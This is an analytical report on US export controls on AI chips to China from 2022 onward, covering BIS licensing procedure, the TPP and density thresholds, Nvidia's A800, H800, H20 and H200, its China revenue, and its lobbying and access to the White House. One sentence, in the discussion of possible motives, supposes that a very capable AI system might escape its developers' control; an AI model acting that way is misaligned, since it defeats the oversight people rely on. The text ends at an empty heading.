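# Commercial and national-security motives in US AI chip export policy, 2022 to 2025

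## How US chip export controls work and why they were imposed

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules and decides licence applications, gave national security as its main reason. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide, which the Trump administration withdrew in May. That year the Trump administration also approved large chip sales to the Gulf, stopped the American chip designer Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China, and then allowed the sales again in return for a share of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service reported in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that some former officials worried the government was trading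 security decisions for money or trade concessions. The administration said its policy did not compromise security.

### Why the United States can restrict chips

Training a large AI system takes vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and graphics processing units (GPUs) perform many of them at once. A developer with more or better chips can train larger systems in less time and serve more users. Data, algorithms and skilled engineers matter too, but they are hard for a government to stop at a border. Chips are physical goods, and very few factories can make the best ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs that go into them. That was a little too strong by 2025, since the Chinese company Huawei had its own AI chips, but it explains why the United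 States was able to restrict supply.

American companies design most of these chips and pay factories abroad, chiefly in Taiwan, to make them. A GPU shipped to China may therefore never enter the United States, and a law that covered only goods leaving the country would miss it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export regulations to a foreign-made item if specified American technology or software produced it, or if it came from a plant whose major equipment is a product of American technology. BIS had used the rule in 2020 against chips made for Huawei. Its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added a version for advanced computing with two further conditions. The chip must reach the performance limits that BIS set, and someone must know that it is going to China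 or into a product bound for China. A factory in Taiwan can therefore need US government permission to ship to a Chinese customer.

The same rule contained a version for supercomputers and a stricter one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign parties it considers a security or foreign-policy risk. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made abroad, so ordinary controls would do little to limit the American contribution.

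### What the law allows officials to weigh

The legal authority for the controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the Act as giving the president broad and permanent power. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the system in force by declaring an emergency. The Act directs the president to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and on the Director of National Intelligence.

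In the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), Congress says the government should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary to further American foreign policy or to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. An official who considers Nvidia's lost sales before tightening a rule is therefore following the Act. Taking payment for a licence is much harder to justify legally, because the Constitution forbids duties on exports and the Act forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licences.

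US export controls served mixed purposes before the Act. Just after the Second World War, Congress kept controls mainly to keep scarce goods at home and hold prices down, and the Export Control Act of 1949 named the domestic economy alongside foreign policy and national security. Commercial pressure has also helped loosen controls. The Congressional Research Service (2020) wrote that BIS had over time dropped licence requirements for much of American technology trade with China, partly because the technologies had become widely available and partly "in response to business pressures".

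### One licence application

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its leading Blackwell line, to approved customers in China. Nvidia still needed licences, and its applications show how the licensing procedure is supposed to work and how pressure affects it.

*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations sets out the licensing procedure. The company files an application that names the chip, the parties and the intended use. BIS then has 9 days from registering the application to check the classification and ask for anything missing. Within that time it must also approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it because no licence is necessary, or send it to other departments. The H200 applications went to the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, according to five anonymous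 sources in *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*, a Reuters report published by The Standard.

Defense reviews license applications mainly for risks to national security and regional stability, and BIS cited regional stability when it placed controls on AI chips in 2022. Energy reviews them for nuclear proliferation risks. State covers the widest range of concerns, including regional stability, missile technology, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law, and one that misses the deadline loses its chance to object.

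If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days. A department that still disagrees has another 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days to decide. After that, the head of a dissenting department has 5 days to appeal to the president. Together with the first 9 days and the 30 days of review, these periods add up to 90 days, the government's limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president.

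The review period pauses in several cases, including during negotiations with the applicant over conditions, checks on the foreign buyer and requests for assurances from another government. If BIS intends to deny a license, it notifies the company in writing, and the company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the company then has 45 days to appeal.

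The president had already announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China when the departments began their review. An administration official told Reuters that the review would still be thorough. In January 2026 BIS changed the formal policy from a presumption of denial (refusal unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant the licence) to case-by-case review. The departments then appear to have argued over terms. Reuters, in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*, relayed a Financial Times report that Commerce had finished its analysis while State was pressing for tougher restrictions. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the government was willing to let ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, buy the chips, but that Nvidia had not accepted a requirement to vet customers to keep the chips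 from China's military. By mid-May, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, about ten Chinese companies had approval, each for up to 75,000 chips. None had received any, and Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. If these accounts are right, the review delayed the sales and added conditions without reopening the question of whether to allow them.

The outside departments also depend on BIS for much of what they know. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that reviewers lacked ready access to reports on the reliability of foreign buyers. Some officials had recommended denial simply to start the dispute procedure and see the full file. Defense officials named seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions already agreed by the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged doing so for five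 and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Seven licences are few, and BIS's explanation may well be correct, but Defense officials had discovered the changes only while searching old files for precedents.

The licensing workload at BIS has grown while staffing has barely changed. GAO counted 217 positions on the licensing side of BIS in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, to almost 38,000. BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, as Transport Topics reported in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

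Processing has since slowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 62 days over about 30,500 applications in the calendar year, which is within the 90-day limit. The average in 2023 was 38 days, according to Zheng (2026), *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey for the US-China Business Council. The 62-day average covers only completed applications, so it leaves out those that BIS has never answered. Two thirds of the companies in Zheng's survey had licences pending for three months or more, and 31% for one to two years. Only 31 companies took part, and the council represents firms that want to sell to China, so the percentages can't be generalized to all exporters. However, they show that some applications wait far longer than 90 days.

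These delays give senior officials a good deal of power, since an unanswered application blocks a sale without anyone having to state a reason. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in the 2026 Tom's Hardware article *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, found that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, insisted on personally examining nearly every application.

### The reasons given in 2022

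BIS opened the October 2022 rule by listing how China was using advanced chips and supercomputers. They sped up military decisions, planning and logistics, and supported autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. They improved the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. They also powered AI surveillance of citizens "without regard for basic human rights". In one case, China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors to build two supercomputers that the US government believed were being used for nuclear weapons work.

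BIS also said it could no longer rely on controls based on a buyer's purpose, because China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian research and industry to the defence sector, made it harder to tell which goods would end up in military hands. It therefore required licences for exports to all of China and reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It also restricted chipmaking equipment because it considered China's ability to produce such chips at home in itself contrary to American interests.

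Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the earlier policy as a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

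An official who favors the sliding scale can approve the sale of an older chip to China as long as America keeps a better one. An official who wants the largest possible lead has to oppose any sale that narrows it, even to a buyer with no military connection. Both can truthfully call their policy national security, and much of the later dispute over the H20 and H200 is between these two positions.

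In his speech, Sullivan also presented technological leadership as a source of economic growth, and mentioned the $52 billion that Congress had just authorised for the American chip industry. He praised the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as proof that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm. A government could also offer to lift such controls in a negotiation, though Sullivan did not propose this.

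### Five possible motives

Officials motivated by national security will refuse a sale they consider dangerous at any price. They will set limits based on what a chip can do and accept the loss to American companies. They may loosen a control, but only when a relevant fact changes, such as China becoming able to buy an equivalent chip elsewhere or a new safeguard making military use less likely. Since people disagree about what is dangerous, the fairest test is to compare officials' decisions with their own earlier judgement. If they allow the sale of a chip they had called a threat, and can cite no change except a better offer, that is strong evidence against a national-security motive.

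AI safety is a narrower concern and in some ways a more demanding one. A very capable AI system might escape its developers' control, or might give any user the means to do mass harm. Someone worried about this would care how much computing power any developer gathers and how well it protects its models from theft, whether it is in Texas, Abu Dhabi or Beijing. They would still be concerned if the buyer's government were friendly to the United States. BIS did not give this reason in the background to the October 2022 rule, which discusses only the danger of what the Chinese state would do with the chips.

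If company revenue drives export policy, controls will loosen most where lost sales are largest, after officials have heard from companies, and a chip's market will matter more than its capabilities. Companies rarely argue from revenue alone. Zheng's survey report argues that delays reduce American companies' sales, which leaves less money for research and so weakens innovation and "economic security". That reasoning may be sound, but it also lets a company present nearly any lost sale as a security problem, so it matters whether officials tested the claim or simply accepted it.

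A desire to raise government revenue is easier to detect, because someone has to pay. Officials who wanted revenue would attach a charge to the export licence, base it on the value of the sale rather than its risk, prefer large sales to small ones, and hesitate to block a chip that sells well. But a president might demand a payment mainly to show off a good deal. A charge is therefore strong evidence that money was a factor in the decision, but weaker evidence that it was the deciding one.

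If a government uses export controls for bargaining, it will tighten them before talks or during a dispute and loosen them when the other side makes a concession, even one unrelated to chips. For example, the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report describes how BIS lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The sequence alone does not prove that one was exchanged for the other, but there is no obvious security reason why a supply of magnets would make the software safer to sell.

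### Why official statements do not settle the question

Because the Act allows controls only for security or foreign policy, an official with any of these motives has to justify controls on one of those two grounds. Officials also use these grounds to justify loosening controls. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced chips to protect national security. In January 2026 its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the United States would let the much more powerful H200 into China "to strengthen national security". The bureau's annual report for fiscal 2025 lists the restriction of the H20 among its achievements but omits the approval of H20 sales that August, within the same fiscal year. These statements show how the government wished to justify its decisions, but the omission is a reason not to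 treat any of them as a full account.

A single decision can also serve several motives. When Trump announced the H200 sales, he mentioned a 25% fee for the government and said the sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was among those who argued that American chips would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the National Security Council under Biden, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" and could not imagine how the departments would certify the exports. Company revenue, government revenue and one theory of security all favoured approval, so the deciding motive cannot be inferred from the approval alone. The reported quarrel between State and Commerce suggests that the officials involved may not have shared a motive.

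The details of a decision are better evidence of motive, especially the options officials rejected. Trump had earlier suggested he might allow sales of a weaker version of Blackwell to China, but he backed away and chose the H200. An administration that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to back away, though political opposition could explain the change just as well as security concerns.

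Decisions in which the motives conflict are even better evidence. The October 2022 rule shut Nvidia's two best chips out of the Chinese market and raised no money for the Treasury. Former officials later recalled that US practice at the time was to refuse when Beijing tried to negotiate over export controls. Security, in one of its two senses, explains the rule well, whereas bargaining explains it poorly and neither corporate nor government revenue explains it. The rule cost Nvidia less than it first seemed to, because BIS had defined the banned chips by numerical thresholds and the company could design new chips that fell below them.

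## Performance limits and the chips Nvidia designed to meet them

With numerical limits, a company can check before shipping whether a chip needs a licence, but it can also work out exactly what it may still sell without one. Twice between 2022 and 2025, the US government set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip just below it, Chinese customers bought the chip, and the government then restricted that chip as well.

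### The October 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence only for chips that reached two limits at once. One limit, for computing power, was 4,800. BIS calculated a chip's computing power by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits used to store each value. A chip could reach the limit with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so a company gained nothing by quoting its chip's speed at a different precision.

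BIS set the other limit, on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to wait if the links between them are too slow to share results quickly. A fast chip with slow links should be less useful for training than its arithmetic speed suggests. BIS did not count the data that a chip exchanges with its own working memory, an omission that became important with the H20.

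The rules restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by lowering just one. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted A100 and H100 with slower links. CSET confirms that Nvidia designed its chips for China around link speed.

The H800's slower links did not stop a capable Chinese company from training a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the chip for a training run with an estimated cost of $5.576 million, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The estimate leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final, successful run, so it greatly understates what the model cost. A later ban could not take back the H800s that Nvidia had already delivered.

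### The October 2023 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new limits in October 2023. BIS explained in the new rule that some chips outside the 2022 limits had turned out to offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It therefore dropped the limit on link speed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), so a chip with enough computing power now needed a licence however slow its links were. In one reply to a public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the link-speed limit, but the published text does not contain it.

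BIS also gave its measure of computing power a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a stricter definition, after companies complained that they could not tell what counted as an operation. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these computations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. Exporters must ignore the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, called sparsity.

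The second new measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. BIS counted all silicon that carries processing circuits and has modern, non-planar transistors. It used the two measures to set the following limits for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
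| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |

BIS added density to stop customers from buying many small chips and combining them. If Nvidia cut a processor with a TPP of 15,800 and a density of 19.4 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,950. That is below 4,800, so a limit on TPP alone would not restrict any of them. But their density would still be 19.4, so each would need a licence under the 2023 rule. Nvidia would have to cut the processor into ten parts to bring each below a TPP of 1,600, and a customer would then have to pay for ten sets of packaging, memory and links.

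The rule was more lenient towards chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers. These limits did not apply to such chips below a TPP of 4,800, and exporters could use the notice procedure for those above it.

### Working out the sums for the H100, H200 and H20

According to an article by Chip Guest, the H100's speed is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed, so the rule uses half that figure, about 990 trillion. Multiplying 990 by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800.

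The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because both chips contain the same processor. Its memory is larger and faster, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures give a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368.

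| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | about 15,800 | 19.4 |
| H200 | 990 | about 15,800 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the limit of 2,400, and its performance density of 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with its TPP. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice to BIS. Nvidia could have designed a stronger chip and used the notice procedure, but officials would have had 25 days to object.

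Dividing TPP by density gives a silicon area of roughly 816 square millimetres for both the H100 and the H20. Nvidia seems to have used the same silicon design for both and disabled part of it in the H20. Wccftech found 78 active processor cores in the H20, compared with 132 in the H100 version with the most cores. The core count fell by 41% but TPP fell by 85%, so Nvidia must also have slowed the arithmetic in the remaining cores. The disabled silicon still counted towards the chip's area, which helped keep its density low.

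The H20's weaker processor and large piece of silicon may explain how quickly it appeared. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) published the specifications of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on November 9, about three weeks after BIS announced the limits. Nvidia already had samples and planned to begin mass production within a month. The three analysts had believed the new rule closed every loophole, and they described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

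The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at nine times the permitted maximum, and IFP puts it at almost ten times. These multiples make sense only if the maximum is 1,600, a level that the H20 also exceeds. The H200's processing power is 6.6 times the 2,400 limit that constrained the H20. That is still a very large excess, and it is close to the ratio between the two chips' processing power.

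### Why the H20 is good at running models

The H20's low TPP makes it a poor chip for training. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, depends much more on how fast the chip can read its memory. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits covered that speed, known as memory bandwidth. The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.4 for the H100, and it has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80.

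A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and do a small amount of arithmetic with each. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read in 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which the H20 can do in half a millisecond. Its processor is therefore idle most of the time, and a faster one would hardly speed up the answer.

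The H100 takes about 20.6 milliseconds to read the same model, so it generates about 49 tokens per second, compared with 57 for the H20. This is close to the 20% advantage that Patel and colleagues reported for the H20. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a similar figure and reports that the H20 also has a 25% shorter delay between tokens at low batch sizes (when the chip handles few requests at once).

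The H20's advantage shrinks as the number of requests grows. A chip can read the parameters once and use them for many users' answers, but it has to do the arithmetic separately for each. With 100 users in the same example, the H20 would need about 47 milliseconds of arithmetic for each round of tokens, while the H100 would need about 7 and would still be limited by how fast it can read its memory. The H100 becomes faster somewhere above 40 users. These simplified estimates ignore the memory that each conversation takes up, where the H20's extra 16 gigabytes help, but they show why the H20 is better than the H100 for only some inference.

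Arithmetic speed limits training even more than it limits serving many users at once, because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. A developer would need between six and seven H20s to match one H100 for training.

In 2023 it was reasonable to think that training mattered most, since a country that could not train an advanced model would have none of its own to run. The distinction between training and inference has since become less clear. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that inference has become central to training and to improving models already in use. For example, a developer can have a model attempt many problems and then train it on the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so a chip that is good at inference also contributes to training.

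### The December 2024 controls on memory

The H20 gets its bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of HBM to China. Chinese chip designers such as Huawei need HBM as much as Nvidia does, and IFP describes China's capacity to make it as extremely limited. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated that Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth as early as the next generation, but it named the HBM controls as an obstacle.

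The new controls made it harder for China to build its own competitor to the H20 but did not stop sales of the H20, because they covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately and exempted memory already attached to a processor. Huawei could not freely buy memory stacks for its own chips, while its Chinese customers could still get 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory with every H20. The memory controls made sense as a limit on Chinese manufacturing, and the performance limits made sense as a limit on training. Together they protected Nvidia's position in the Chinese market, whether or not anyone intended that.

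### What Nvidia earned in China

Nvidia's sales in China grew quickly under the limits. *Segment Information*, a note in the company's accounts, lists revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong.

| Year ending in late January | Revenue from China ($ billions) | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year ending in January 2025, the first full year under the October 2023 limits, and grew almost as fast as its sales elsewhere. It fell the following year, after the government restricted the H20 in April 2025.

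These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips. Sales are classified by the location of the customer's headquarters, so the figures include a Chinese company's purchase for a data centre in Malaysia but not an American company's purchase for an office in Shanghai. Nvidia adopted this method in late 2025, so the totals in its earlier filings are not comparable. The limits may still have cost Nvidia revenue despite the growth, since Chinese customers would probably have bought many H100s if they could.

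The H20 had become a large business. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales, about a tenth of its revenue, for the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, even though the licence requirement took effect on April 9. Some buyers may have been stockpiling in case of a ban, so the quarter may not be typical.

### Raimondo's warnings

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Secretary of Commerce, knew about the new chips almost immediately. On December 2, 2023, she told a defence conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a "particular cut line" and the chip still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". *We cannot let China get these chips* (Martin, 2023) reported that she singled out Nvidia. She acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience were "a little cranky" about losing revenue, and told them that national security mattered more than short-term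 revenue.

Raimondo was asking companies to respect the purpose of the limits as well as the numbers. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* quotes her as saying that government and industry had to reach a point where officials could state their national security goal. This is hard to ask of a company with shareholders and competitors. BIS had written two months earlier that companies' compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", in reply to a suggestion that these programmes made new controls unnecessary. Nvidia had followed the rules as written with the H20.

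She did not carry out the threat. The H20 stayed on sale for the remaining 13 months of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration restricted it 16 months after her speech.

### Compromise or mistake

Officials may have left the gaps in the limits on purpose, to preserve as much trade as they thought safe. Much of what BIS wrote in October 2023 supports this explanation. It described its approach as calibrated and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. In reply to a comment on the benefits of trade with China, BIS agreed that continued trade was important and said it had chosen focused controls to restrict what security required while "not impairing trade for civil applications". It also denied that the controls were meant to protect American industry from competition.

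The notice procedure is stronger evidence than these statements because it had practical consequences. BIS believed that a developer with enough resources could use the chips in this class to train large AI systems, but it still let exporters send them to China without a licence unless officials objected within 25 days. If BIS had wanted to remove every risk, it would have required licences for these chips too. It evidently accepted some risk in exchange for some trade, as the Export Control Reform Act allows.

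The other explanation is that BIS made technical mistakes and corrected them when it found out. The 2022 limits fit this explanation well. BIS said it had learned of the nearly comparable chips after the rule came out, and it described the new density limit as a way to prevent "technical workarounds". It then removed the limit that Nvidia had designed around. If officials had meant to let China buy chips as useful for training as the H800, they would have had little reason to ban them a year later. They may still have chosen narrow limits in 2022 partly to protect trade, and then found they had misjudged how much a slow link would matter.

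The H20 is harder to explain in this way. BIS stated that it had revised the limits to cover chips for training AI. By that standard they worked, since Nvidia had to give up 85% of the H100's computing power to make the H20. BIS may have overlooked memory bandwidth at a time when inference seemed less important. IFP takes roughly this view, arguing that the reasons for the controls were sound but that the government failed to keep up with the technology.

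An oversight can explain the limits set in October 2023, but not why the H20 stayed on sale for the next year and a half. Patel and colleagues had published the H20's advantage in inference by early November 2023, and Raimondo publicly criticised the redesigned chips a few weeks later. When BIS wrote the HBM controls in 2024, it clearly understood that memory was important for AI chips. By then officials were choosing to allow H20 sales, or at least failing to agree to stop them.

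BIS could have restricted H20 sales faster than by replacing its performance limits. Replacing the first limits had taken a year, and Raimondo complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, so slow procedure might excuse a delay in setting new ones. But the October 2022 rule also required a licence for chips that an exporter knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer, and it allowed BIS to impose this requirement on a particular company by letter. The rule defined a supercomputer partly as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large house. The H20 performs 44 trillion such operations per second, so roughly 4,550 of them in that space would qualify. IFP urged BIS to use this part of the rules to block H20 shipments immediately. A letter might not have stopped every sale, because the power applied to particular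 buyers and uses, but it could have stopped sales to the largest data centres.

The 2022 gap therefore looks mainly like a mistake, and the H20 like a mistake that officials came to tolerate. Why they tolerated it is less clear. They may have thought that a chip so weak at training did little harm, or that Huawei would take over the market if Nvidia left. Concern for Nvidia's revenue, which by 2024 had doubled from the year before, would also have led them to tolerate it.

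## How Nvidia lobbied and gained access to decision-makers

Nvidia spent little on lobbying while the Biden administration allowed H20 sales to China. In 2025 its spending rose almost eightfold, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump repeatedly. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, concludes that the technology industry's "spending paid off" that year. Nvidia won several decisions in 2025 but lost two important ones, and it spent about two thirds of that year's lobbying money after Trump had agreed to let H20 sales to China resume.

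### Registered lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in mid-2022, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). It returned to lobbying that December, two months after the first chip controls, and had reported spending a total of $6.19 million by the end of 2025.

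| Period | Nvidia's reported spending |
|---|---|
| January to November 2022 | None |
| December 2022 to December 2023 | About $600,000 |
| 2024 | $640,000 |
| 2025 | $4.95 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |

Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending was about a thousandth of what it earned from the H20 in a single quarter, so even a slim chance of keeping the chip on sale would have justified the expense.

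Nvidia spent close to $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of the year, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reported, but only $620,000 in the second, when Huang was trying to get the H20 ban lifted. Spending then tripled to $1.9 million in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). U.S. Senate records show that Nvidia became a client of two outside lobbying firms in August, after the ban was reversed. Legis1, a lobbying tracker, counted ten lobbyists in one new registration, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader.

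Much of this later lobbying concerned Congress, where members were writing their own limits. Nvidia reported spending $1.44 million in the fourth quarter, in a filing summarised by Quiver Quantitative that listed the Chip Security Act, the annual defence bill and changes to the export regulations. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia in December 2026 of spending $5 million to defeat one of his bills. Nvidia spent almost exactly that amount on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, so it must have spent less on that one bill.

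Nvidia's own filings do not include what its trade association spends. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). Other chip companies belong to the association, so the sum can't simply be added to Nvidia's own lobbying spending. CBS's sources also said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

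Other technology companies spent far more on lobbying than Nvidia in 2025. Meta spent $26.29 million, Alphabet $16.62 million and Microsoft $10.1 million, according to Issue One. Those companies also lobby on privacy, children's safety and digital taxes, so the gap in spending on chip exports alone is probably much smaller.

A comparison with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is more useful because Anthropic wanted stricter chip controls. Anthropic spent $920,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, about 50% more than Nvidia, but the government then decided in Nvidia's favor on the H20 chip. Nvidia outspent Anthropic in the following quarter, but by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead again, with $1.97 million against $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Both companies also lobbied on other subjects,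 but even so, nobody could have predicted the H20 decision from the amounts they spent.

### Huang's direct line to Trump

An export licence application normally starts with BIS staff and reaches the president only if the departments cannot agree, but Huang could go directly to Trump. In Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* (March 2026), an anonymous White House official said that a company with such access could skip months of lobbying, and that the departments were often left to settle the details. A White House spokesman told Transformer that Trump kept open lines to business leaders, but that only the interest of the American people influenced his decisions.

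Huang described his relationship with Trump under oath on December 1, 2026, in an interview with two House committees. The transcript accompanied the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026) reports that he named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. Huang also said of Trump, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service."

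Huang said that Trump first asked for the government to receive 50% of H200 sales, that Huang suggested 15%, and that Trump decided on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Trump had told a similar story about the H20 in August 2025, saying that he had wanted 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

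In July 2025, Trump told an audience in Washington that he had considered breaking up Nvidia before he knew about Huang and the company's position in the market, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*. He may have been embellishing for the crowd, but this is his own account of changing his mind about the company.

By 2026 Trump sometimes sought Huang out. In May he phoned Huang and asked him to join a trip to Beijing, and Huang flew to Alaska to board the president's plane, according to Semafor. *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that intelligence officials had by then briefed Trump twice about Huang's relationship with a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, whom they suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was a spy, and Huang told the Senate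 that he had not believed she was one and had never given her confidential information. When Huang briefly lost his job in November, Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

### Public arguments

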